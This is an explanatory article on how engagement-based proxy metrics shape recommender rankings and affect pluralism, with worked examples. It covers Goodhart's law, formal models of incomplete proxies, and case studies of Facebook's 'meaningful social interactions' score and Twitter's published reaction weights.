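# Proxy metrics in recommender systems and their effect on pluralism

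## How recommenders are scored, and what the score leaves out

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, articles or songs, for each user. Social networks, news aggregators, streaming services and online shops use them. Most order items by predicted engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, reshares and viewing time. Engagement is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure, such as people finding what they read worthwhile or the public encountering a range of sources and views.

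The first recommenders appeared in the mid-1990s, according to *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held in 2020 with researchers, product managers and journalists. One of them, GroupLens, asked readers of the Usenet discussion forums to rate posts with a single keystroke. Netflix's early system relied on star ratings. It was difficult to get people to rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to what users did anyway, such as clicking a headline or buying a product. By the mid-2000s Google News was using each reader's click history to choose stories.

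There is a sensible case for ranking by engagement, because a recommender that gets none has no users, whatever it recommends and however its owner makes money. Even public-interest organisations such as the BBC do it. The difficulty is that optimising for engagement changes other things too.

### How a feed is built

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022), which has co-authors from Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, describes a design that most large recommenders share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates for one user at one moment. A machine-learning model predicts how likely that user is to react to each candidate in each of several ways. The system multiplies each predicted probability by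 a weight, adds up the results for each candidate, and ranks the candidates from highest total to lowest. Many platforms add other signals to the sum, such as the credibility of the source.

The total is the ranking score. In its simplest form, with three reactions, it is

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(like) + w₃ × P(reply).

In an invented example, a recommender scores two posts, a newspaper's report on a council budget and an insult aimed at the mayor. A click counts for 1, a like for 2 and a reply for either 3 or 10.

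| Post | P(click) | P(like) | P(reply) | Score, reply = 3 | Score, reply = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget report | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Insult | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The budget report ranks first when replies have a weight of 3, and the insult ranks first when the weight is 10. The order flips at exactly 5. Users' tastes and the model's predictions are the same in the last two columns. The only difference is the reply weight, which a product team changed, as Facebook did in 2018 when it assigned new point values to comments and reshares.

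Each weight is meant to reflect how strongly a reaction signals value to the user. In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) argue that weights should also depend on how accurately a model can predict the reaction and how easily content producers can provoke it. Some reactions are harder to predict because they leave much less data. If replies are rare, a heavy weight on them multiplies the model's errors along with the useful signal.

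The formula also scores items one at a time, so it cannot account for diversity, which is a property of the whole list. In Partnership on AI's example, a naive news ranker might fill all ten top places with stories about Donald Trump because each does well alone. Many systems therefore make a last pass that compares the top items with one another and spreads out topics or sources, but the ranking score has already shaped the list by then.

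### The three places where a metric acts

Engagement enters recommender systems most visibly through the ranking score. Engineers also use metrics to decide which ranking models to build and which to launch.

Before releasing a new model, a team usually tests it offline by checking how well it predicts the clicks in logs of past behaviour. These logs record reactions only to what the previous system displayed. An article that the old system ranked low has few clicks, and the log alone doesn't show whether readers disliked it or never saw it. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Lee and Tong, 2026) describes the same difficulty at Netflix, where raw views and clicks mix the quality of a title with the behaviour of the model, the way the page presents the title and the size of the audience it reached. A model may therefore score well offline partly because it reproduces the previous system's rankings.

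Models that pass go to an A/B test, in which the platform randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one and compares their behaviour. At this stage, engagement can count against a feature designed to promote diversity. Stray and colleagues describe a hypothetical team that wants to widen the political range of a news feed. The team defines useful diversity, has people label examples, trains a model on the labels and adds that model to the ranking. If the A/B test then finds more diversity but less engagement, people inside the company negotiate over the change. If it is kept, the team may set a "guardrail", a limit on how far colleagues' later changes may reduce diversity. Without one, many small launches, each justified by a little more engagement, can undo the feature.

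A recommender also keeps learning after launch, so a test result may not last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment with a temporary change meant to improve users' digital well-being. The change showed users different content, and their reactions became new training data. The recommender's later behaviour was consistent with a reversal of the intended effect.

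### Pluralism, diversity and exposure

Pluralism means that many independent sources and viewpoints exist and can reach the public. It describes a society's media as a whole rather than a single feed, so research on recommenders uses narrower quantities.

Source diversity is how many different outlets or authors a system recommends, and how evenly it recommends them. This is how people usually understand media pluralism, and it is the easiest part to count. A News Quality Initiative panel, whose work Partnership on AI describes, reviewed a local news feed for Des Moines, Iowa, and found that four outlets supplied 85 of 100 articles that appeared in the top five. The panel called for more outlets but did not say how many would be enough.

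Viewpoint diversity is how many different positions on an issue appear in a feed, and how evenly. It can vary independently of source diversity. If ten newspapers print the same agency report, a feed that carries all ten has ten sources but only one account of events. A single newspaper with a good opinion page can supply several positions on a tax. Reading more sources also doesn't necessarily make a person's news more balanced. Stray and colleagues cite surveys in which social media users read a wider range of news outlets than non-users and also read more partisan ones.

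Exposure is what the system puts in front of people. It differs from availability, because a platform can host thousands of outlets and show a typical user twelve, and from consumption, because a user may scroll past every unfamiliar source in a varied feed. Availability, exposure and clicks can therefore move in different directions, and an engagement log contains good data only on clicks.

The measured diversity of exposure also depends on whether it is counted per user or across the whole audience. Suppose a service shows half its users only left-wing commentary and the other half only right-wing commentary. Its total output is balanced, but no user sees both sides. If it then shows everyone the same two columns, one from each side, each user's exposure widens, but the number of authors who reach anyone may fall sharply. A claim that a recommender "increased diversity" is therefore hard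 to interpret without knowing which count was used.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Thomas and Uminsky recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020) that central banks in several countries had set targets for quantities with a stable relationship to inflation, and in most cases the relationship then broke down. Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

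Several different processes produce this result. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four.

The mildest variant of Goodhart's law is regressional. If the metric is M = G + noise, where G is the goal, then selecting items with a high M selects partly for G and partly for noise. When a ranker picks ten stories out of a thousand by predicted clicks, some are picked because readers value them and others because a teasing headline raised their clicks. Clickbait, in Partnership on AI's phrase, "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". This effect occurs with any inexact metric. The selected stories are still better than average, but not as good as their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the effect to drafting basketball players on height alone, and treats it as the easiest variant to correct for with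 ordinary statistics.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a proxy pushes a system beyond the conditions in which anyone observed the proxy's correlation with the goal. Google once took longer watch time as a sign that YouTube's viewers were happier with what they found, which is plausible for ordinary amounts of viewing. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, argued that pursuing even more watch time favoured conspiracy theories, because viewers who come to believe that the rest of the media is lying stay on YouTube. If he is right, the longest viewing times had a different cause from moderate ones, and data on moderate viewing did not reveal it.

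In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. For example, readers who enjoy an article may leave comments. A platform that notices this and adds a pop-up asking for comments will get more of them, but readers won't enjoy the article any more than before. Similarly, moving an item to the top of the page can raise its clicks without improving it.

In the adversarial variant, other people change their behavior to score well on the metric. Thomas and Uminsky list fake clicks, reviews and followers, and the markets that sell them. Honest producers adapt too, which is why Milli, Pierson and Garg include resistance to strategic behavior among the properties of a good weight. Diversity metrics could also be gamed. If a platform rewarded the number of outlets in a feed, for example, a publisher could split one newsroom into five brands.

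*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of over-optimising a metric depends on the tail of the gap between goal and metric, that is, on how often very large gaps occur. Depending on the tail, further optimisation either does nothing for the goal (the weak form of the law) or harms it (the strong form). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a harmless case. Suppose goal and error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 4 and 1, and the metric is their sum. Among items whose metric exceeds some high threshold m, the goal then averages about 0.8m, so it keeps rising as selection gets stricter. The correlation between metric and goal within that group is about 4.5/m, which shrinks towards zero as m rises, so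 the metric can no longer be used to identify the best of the top items, though all of them are good.

They also construct a case with the opposite result, in which the errors have a heavy tail and large errors tend to go with low value. As the threshold rises, the average value of the selected items falls towards zero, because an extreme score now almost always means an extreme error. A news feed would then show ten pieces of bait, rather than the ten good stories in arbitrary order of the earlier case. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave it to later empirical work to determine which kind of tail real metrics have.

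### A model in which the proxy omits diversity

The metrics discussed so far are faulty measures of their goals, but ranking scores often contain no term for pluralism at all. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this situation, using a content recommender as its example.

The designer cares about four attributes of the service: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is their sum. Since users have limited attention and a screen has limited space, the squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designer puts revenue and engagement quality into the proxy and leaves out diversity and well-being. The service starts with a chronological or random feed, which is high in diversity and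 well-being.

The arithmetic is simpler if revenue and engagement quality both always equal x, and diversity and well-being both always equal y. When the whole budget is used, x² + y² = 50.

| Revenue, engagement quality (x each) | Diversity, well-being (y each) | Proxy (2x) | Total utility (2x + 2y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
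| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout the table, while total utility rises from 14.1 to 20 and then falls back to 14.1. At first, giving up 0.67 of diversity allows a gain of 3 in revenue. Later the trade becomes unfavorable, and moving x from 6 to 7 reduces diversity by 2.74. A team that watched only the proxy would have no reason to stop at the midpoint.

Diversity falls in every row, even where total utility rises. When total utility peaks, diversity is 29% below its starting value. This loss is acceptable in the model because a unit of revenue counts for as much as a unit of diversity. Anyone who thinks a society needs a certain level of pluralism, whatever it gains in exchange, would object well before the peak.

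Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general result is more severe than the one in the table. They assume that increasing any attribute strictly increases both utility and use of the budget, and that the system pushes the proxy as high as the constraint allows. If the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, if any diversity were left, the system could raise the proxy by giving up a little of it and using the freed budget to increase revenue.

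Their main theorem is that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push total utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a compact set, meaning roughly that going too far in any direction leads to something impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, together with some regularity conditions, are sufficient. In the worked example, the total stops at 14.1 only because squares grow in both directions from zero, so pushing diversity below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it. Even there, a service that began at x = 1 and y = 7, with a total of 16, would end up worse off.

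*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates a small society in which engagement tends to indicate dissatisfaction. Users either cooperate with or cheat their contacts, and they ask the recommender for a new contact only when their current one cheats. A recommender that keeps suggesting cheaters therefore receives the most requests, while one that suggests cooperators soon stops receiving them. Recommenders trained to maximise requests usually left the society worse off than those trained to increase cooperation.

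The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that diversity and engagement share a budget, so that reducing diversity frees room for engagement. If users get bored with sameness, a narrower feed lowers engagement, and a system optimized for engagement will keep some diversity even when diversity isn't an explicit objective. Stray and colleagues report that in industrial settings more diversity typically brings more engagement and satisfaction, up to a point.

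In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment with 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept a frozen version of the recommender, and the other received every update Netflix released. The updates raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of distinct titles each user played by 1.2%. Concentration, measured as the sum of the squared shares of all titles, fell by 5.7% in recommendations and by 1.2% in plays. Aridor and colleagues propose that a recommender with weak information about a user recommends hits by default, and that better predictions replaced some of those hits with moderately popular titles that suited the user more.

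*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model of Netflix viewing to estimate that returning to the type of algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier would reduce engagement by 4%, and that ranking by popularity would reduce it by 12%. Both changes would also make viewing much less diverse. Random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16% and barely increase diversity.

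These results count against any general claim that engagement metrics narrow what people see, but they do not carry over easily to pluralism, because the experiment measured concentration of titles across the whole audience, and a film is not a position on an issue. The least popular half of the catalogue also gained almost nothing. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the new weights on user actions, because they were introduced together with other updates, including better prediction models. Everyone who wrote the 2026 paper worked at Netflix during the project.

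Where the budget assumption does hold, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The system can hold the omitted attributes at their present level while it improves the others, much as a guardrail does. Or people can revise the proxy as conditions change, always including the attributes that currently add the most value for their share of the budget. On the path in the table, the proxy would need revising at x = 5. Both remedies require someone to track diversity, which designers left out of the proxy because it was hard to measure.

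### Popular and niche content

Diversity can also disappear without any conflict over space, because a system fails to identify the users who want something different. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows each user two items per visit. Items are either popular or niche. Every user gets the same moderate value from popular items, set at 1 in the main example. A small fraction p of users love niche items and value them at (1 − p)/p, while the rest dislike them and value them at −1. If p is 5%, the enthusiasts' value is 19. The average value of niche items across all users is zero, the same as closing the app. On each visit, users pick whatever appeals to them most at that moment, including nothing, and the platform counts engagement whenever they pick an item.

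Besbes and colleagues prove that if p is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement shows two popular items to everyone forever. This is because a user with ordinary tastes picks something on 84% of visits when both items are popular, but on 76% when one of them is niche. The enthusiasts cannot make up the difference, because each choice adds the same amount to engagement however much the user values it.

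Their alternative policy starts by showing one item of each type. It uses the user's picks to update the estimated probability that the user is an enthusiast, and switches to two popular items once that probability falls below p. This switch takes slightly more than one visit on average for a user with ordinary tastes. Over a long horizon, with a discount factor of 0.99 per visit, the policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises users' utility by 53.4%.

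The second figure depends a good deal on how the model is set up. As enthusiasts become rarer in the model, each of them values niche content more, so their combined contribution to the average stays about the same. Real minorities don't necessarily become more enthusiastic as they shrink. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations in which the platform doesn't know either distribution of values, and found the same pattern for some distributions of taste but not others. Their model has one type of niche content, and its users don't tire of what they watch or change their minds.

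The size of this small loss of engagement depends on how far ahead the platform looks. At a discount factor of zero, where only the first visit counts, the same policy loses 10.6%. An A/B test that ran for a few days would give a result closer to 10.6% than to 0.12%, so a team that launched whatever won the test would reject a feature that loses almost no engagement in the long run.

The better policy still matches people to their tastes. Once it has learned enough, it keeps showing niche items to the enthusiasts and shows everyone else two popular ones. The public as a whole sees more kinds of content, but most users get the same page that the engagement-maximising policy would have given them.

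## Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score, 2018

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed, the ranked stream of posts that users see when they open the site, would show more posts that lead people to interact with one another. The internal target for the change was a points score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Outsiders know how the score worked because Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to US regulators and Congress in 2021, and journalists obtained copies. Academic researchers have since looked for effects of the change in public data and data supplied by Meta, Facebook's parent company.

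### Why Facebook changed its target

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, expected the change to reduce time spent on Facebook and presented this as a sacrifice for users' well-being. He cited research that found passive viewing, especially of video, worse for people than interacting with others. Adam Mosseri, who ran News Feed, told CNN that the company had slightly overvalued time spent and undervalued interactions.

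Facebook also had a commercial motive, which it publicised less. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Wall Street Journal, 2021), Hagey and Horwitz reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017. Original posts, in which people share their own words or photos, had been declining for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. A data scientist later wrote that the teams studying the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that professionally made video was displacing posts by individuals.

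Each motive required a different measurement. Facebook could ask people whether the feed was good for them, but it had to find out which responses make people post again if it wanted to reverse the decline in posting. Staff did both, and had just over a month to convert the answers into points.

### The points

*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's 2021 report for CNN, described how Facebook set the score's weights. The company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Staff also studied experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many original posts people would write after each kind of response. A heavy weight could therefore mean that people valued an interaction or that it led them to post more.

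On the scale for early 2018, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Event RSVPs earned 30 points according to Hagey and Horwitz, but 15 according to Metz. A comment was significant if it had at least five distinct tokens (roughly, words), so "What a lovely reading room" and "You people make me sick" would both have earned 30 points.

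In an invented example, one page posts a photo of a town's new library, and another posts an attack on the people who voted to pay for it.

| Response | Points each | Library photo | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 likes = 200 | 40 likes = 40 |
| Reactions and reshares without text | 5 | 14 = 70 | 40 = 200 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 3 = 90 | 25 = 750 |
| Total | | 360 | 990 |

The attack gets fewer than half as many responses but scores almost three times as many points, three-quarters of them from comments. A ranking system designed to raise this total will learn to put posts like the attack near the top.

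Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for closeness, which was 0.5 if the people interacting belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers. Suppose interactions between friends count in full. If friends respond to the library photo and strangers quarrel under the attack, the attack's 990 points fall to 297 and the photo scores higher. But most people who respond to a public page are strangers to whoever runs it, so if both posts come from public pages, both totals shrink by the same factor and the attack still scores higher. The multipliers could therefore keep public quarrels from outranking friends' posts, but they could not help a calm news story outrank an angry one.

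Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research non-profit, pointed out to CNN that the documents mentioned no survey about the content of people's posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that "a significant amount" of research had gone into MSI and that the company had tested three strengths of it on some users before the launch. She also said MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking already counted likes, comments and shares.

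### What employees recorded after the launch

The new metric met its goals fairly well. In tests from August 2018, time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using the site each day mostly improved. Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 reporting that, over 2018, MSI had increased the time people spent looking at their News Feeds, along with revenue and daily use. Both results for time may be right, since time on Facebook and time in the feed are different quantities, but neither report reconciles them.

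In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse. According to one memo that Hagey and Horwitz describe, posts from close friends were more trustworthy and people found them more meaningful, but the effect of weighting reshares and comments outweighed this benefit. Other researchers at the company wrote that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

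In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, told Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying, which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti had lost traffic and had an interest in a different algorithm, but Facebook's own staff found something similar. In a November 2018 memo, an employee reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains.

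The change also reduced many publishers' readership. Compared with the previous six months, traffic in the first half of 2018 fell by 12% at ABC News, 13% at BuzzFeed, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site known for local forums. These figures, from the measurement firm Comscore, cover total traffic, so they include losses unrelated to Facebook.

Political parties reported the strongest effect on what they published. Two Facebook researchers wrote in an April 2019 report that one Polish party's social media team had increased its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

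The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own output, and a party that campaigns negatively has reason to blame an algorithm. If the account is right, it shows the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, and the effect directly harmed pluralism. The parties reported that engagement with their positive and policy posts had dropped sharply, so they wrote fewer of them. A later change to the ranking can only reorder existing posts, so it cannot recover proposals that a party never published.

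Facebook disputed how much of this it had caused. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said its spokesman Andy Stone, who noted that some partisan divisions had been growing long before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, the vice president who oversaw News Feed ranking, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems.

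### Downstream MSI

The integrity team's research pointed to one component of the ranking, which staff called downstream MSI. The system predicted the user's own response to a post and also estimated how much commenting and sharing the post would prompt as people passed it on through reshares. A high estimate moved the post up that user's feed.

Facebook has not published the formula, but an invented example shows how a downstream term works. If a significant comment is worth 30 points, a user with a 10% chance of writing one on a cousin's photo adds 3 points to the photo's score. The same user has a 2% chance of resharing a furious post about vaccines. If a reshare would lead to 20 significant comments from other people, the downstream term adds 0.02 × 20 × 30 = 12 points to that post's score. The vaccine post ranks higher, although the user will almost certainly scroll past it. A term like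 this gives people who enjoy arguments some control over what appears in the feeds of people who dislike them.

Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin released the note announcing the change, "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health", along with other files in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* on the news site Gizmodo.

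In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the change to other subjects. She later told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook was thus using MSI to judge any fix for problems that MSI was suspected of causing. The company had evidently been willing to give up one kind of engagement for another goal in 2018, when Zuckerberg adopted MSI knowing that it would reduce time spent, but in 2020 it would not give up MSI in the same way.

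In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of engagement-based metrics outweighed the benefits.

### The angry reaction

Facebook had less trouble giving up the points it awarded for angry reactions. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that from 2017 the ranking counted each emoji reaction as five likes. Nieman Lab (2021) reproduced part of an internal discussion in which an employee asked whether this would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and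 low-quality news.

Facebook gave extra weight to all the new reactions, including "love". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* made this point in objecting to the Post's headline, which suggested that Facebook had singled out anger for a reward. Weighting all of them makes the case a better example of a proxy failing. Engineers assumed that a reaction, which takes an extra step, reflects a stronger feeling than a like, but they did not ask which feeling it was.

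Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it cut the weight of anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. A planning document that Metz quotes shows that staff were undecided between 0 and 0.5 for anger and asked the communications department which was "more externally defendable". After the change, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. Facebook made other changes at the same time, such as ignoring single-character comments, so the new weight for anger may not be the only cause of the improvement.

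The lack of any downside is less surprising given how rare angry reactions were compared with likes. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, angry reactions added only about 3% as many points as likes. Comments and reshares contributed far more to the score, which may be why the proposal to limit downstream MSI met more resistance.

Merrill and Oremus also report that scores had no upper limit, which weakened Facebook's attempts to demote harmful posts. An average post scored a few hundred points, but a few posts reached a billion. The system could halve the score of a post it classified as harmful, but a post with a billion points would still be at the top of the feed after losing half of them.

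Facebook spokeswoman Dani Lever said the company was still working to understand which content creates negative experiences and to reduce the distribution of that content, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

### What pages posted after 2018

The journalists report no internal measurement of how many sources or viewpoints people saw before and after the change. Outside researchers have tried to measure this without access to the feeds. They also lacked the random assignment used in experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election.

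Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, asked 1,115 Americans to donate the lists of public pages and groups they followed. They sampled a tenth of these and collected 193 million posts from 2012 to 2023 through CrowdTangle, a tool Meta provided for tracking public posts. A language model classified the posts as political or non-political, with 97% accuracy on a test set of 500. On average, 18% of the posts these people could have seen were political.

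To estimate the effect of the 2018 update, Zaman and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the years before it, including trends and seasonal patterns, and projected what would have happened without it. The political share of posts was 15.5% above the projection over the first year and 22.1% above it over four years. These increases are relative, so a projected share of 18% would become about 21% over the first year and 22% over four. The number of political posts differed from the projection by less than 1%, so almost all of the rise in share must have come from other posts falling below their projected number, by very roughly 16% over the first year and 22% over four.

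Zaman and colleagues infer that the update filtered low-engagement, non-political posts out of people's feeds but left political posts in because they start discussions. Their data cannot confirm this, because CrowdTangle lists what a page publishes, including posts that the ranking places low in feeds. A fall in the number of posts listed therefore means that pages published less.

Hobby and entertainment pages may have posted less because their posts no longer reached anyone, in which case the metric changed what was available as well as what people saw. They may also have posted less for unrelated reasons, such as the pandemic, which falls within the four-year window along with two national elections. The political share of feeds could have risen, as Zaman and colleagues believe, or fallen, if friends' posts about their own lives replaced posts from pages.

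### Who shared news with whom

Shaw's *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (2025) used data closer to what people saw in their feeds. Meta gave approved researchers monthly counts of how often people saw and shared each widely shared link, with separate counts for five groups of users, from very left-wing to very right-wing. Shaw studied about 811,000 articles from 35 large US outlets, covering January 2017 to January 2019.

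Shaw studied homophily, the degree to which people are connected to others like themselves. Facebook's multipliers reduced the points for interactions between distant users, so people should have received more of their news from politically similar contacts. Shaw could not see individual friendships, so he measured how well shares by one group in one month predicted views by each of the others in the next. If shares by left-wing users lead to many views by left-wing users and few by right-wing users, homophily is high. He reports that it roughly doubled after the update. His coefficients are in logarithms, and converting them exactly gives a larger increase, to between 2.4 and 3.5 times the earlier level.

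Shaw then estimated how three features of news sharing respond to homophily.

| Outcome | Change for each 1% rise in homophily | Implied change if homophily doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in shares between less and more reliable outlets | 0.41% | about 33% |
| Average divisiveness of shared articles | 0.05% | about 4% |
| Partisan sharing | 0.46% | about 38% |

Partisan sharing here means how much more readily people share articles they see from their own side than articles they see from the other side. Shaw explains the increase with a model in which users want approval and fear being called out for spreading falsehoods. When their posts reach mostly like-minded people, users can win more approval and are less likely to be called out for sharing something doubtful.

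Although sharing became more partisan after the update, the articles in users' feeds became slightly less like-minded. This was probably because Facebook showed fewer posts from the publishers that users had chosen to follow, which tended to match their politics. A platform that monitored only the political balance of its feeds would have recorded a small improvement and missed the change in sharing.

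There is fairly good evidence that reliability problems increased. Shares of less reliable outlets rose by about a fifth, while shares of more reliable ones fell by about the same proportion. The two groups had moved in parallel before January 2018, and neither web traffic nor Google searches for the same outlets show a similar split. However, the reliability ratings are mostly based on a 2017 survey of how much Americans trusted each outlet. BuzzFeed scores 0.04 on this scale, below the conspiracy site Infowars at 0.11.

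Attributing the changes to homophily is harder. The estimates in the table are based on 18 monthly observations, nine on each side of the update, and assume that the update affected sharing only by changing who was connected to whom. But the update also rewarded comments and reshares directly and reduced posts from publishers. Facebook made a separate change that month to favour trusted news sources, which Shaw allows for in his analysis of reliability. The results on divisiveness are the weakest, because a machine-learning model estimated most of the scores from headlines and did badly at both ends of the scale.

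In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2025), Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues used the same Meta dataset but covered more news domains (1,231) and a longer period (2017 to 2020). They measured an ideological gap, the difference in average political leaning between the sites conservatives clicked on and the sites liberals clicked on. Engagement with news fell until the end of 2017 and then rose for two years. Around this turn, the ideological gap, which had been shrinking, widened moderately. The range of political leanings in the clicks of liberal and centrist users also narrowed abruptly. The share of clicks going to low-quality sites dropped in March 2018 and then recovered.

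Fraxanet and colleagues suggest that a ranking that gives extra weight to comments also gives extra weight to the tastes of strongly partisan users, because these users comment far more per article seen than moderate users do. This mechanism does not depend on friendship networks. Reshares are more evenly spread across the political range.

Data from 2020 complicate any simple link between engagement and division. Early that year, around the time Facebook reportedly reduced the weight of reshares, engagement with news fell, but the ideological gap grew by much more than in 2018. Fraxanet and colleagues note that the company kept a high weight on comments, which may have increased the relative influence of partisans. They make no causal claim for either year, and the pandemic began at the same time as the 2020 changes, with an election following. Shaw used the same dataset, so the two studies'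 agreement about 2018 is weaker confirmation than if their data came from separate sources.

### The later demotion of news

The August 2021 tests, which gave predicted comments and shares less weight in ranking political posts, were part of a broader policy of showing less political content. Meta began testing this policy that February, applied it worldwide in 2022 and ended it in January 2025. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz et al., 2025) compares 5.2 million posts by 40 national US news organisations, published from 2016 to February 2025, with posts from 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart and the National Football League.

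Reactions to news posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, a far larger change than in 2018. Over the same period, reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. The news organisations did not post less, and visits to a subset of their websites stayed relatively stable, so a general loss of interest in news is unlikely to explain the fall. Reactions are only a proxy for visibility, since people can see a post without reacting to it. National outlets may also have fared differently from small or local ones.

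Zaman and colleagues also applied their method to the 2021 policy. They found that the number of political posts fell by about half a percent, with no significant change in their share, and concluded that users would hardly have noticed. But if Talaga and colleagues are right, users stopped seeing most news posts in those years. Counts of what pages publish may not reflect a very large change in what feeds show, and this limitation also applies to Zaman and colleagues' result for 2018.

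The policy had mixed results for pluralism. Low-quality outlets, which had drawn the most reactions per post, lost the most, until outlets at every quality level received similarly few. High-quality outlets also lost most of their reactions. When Meta ended the policy, average reactions to a news post rose from 633 to 1,193, and the gains went to low- and medium-quality outlets. The data end five weeks after Meta announced the change, during the first weeks of Donald Trump's second presidency, so the increase could be due to the new ranking, the news, or both.

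## Twitter and X: counting replies, likes and reading time

On 31 March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company and four months before he renamed it X, Twitter released code for "For You", a ranked feed that mixes posts from accounts users follow with posts from accounts they don't follow. A separate file listed the weight of each predicted reaction. Outsiders had learned Facebook's weights from leaked documents, and in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote that no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before.

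### The published weights

In 2023 Twitter gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a retweet a weight of 1. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes the first version of the file, in which a reply had a weight of 27. Twitter soon cut this to 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. If the post's author was likely to engage with the reply, the weight was 75.

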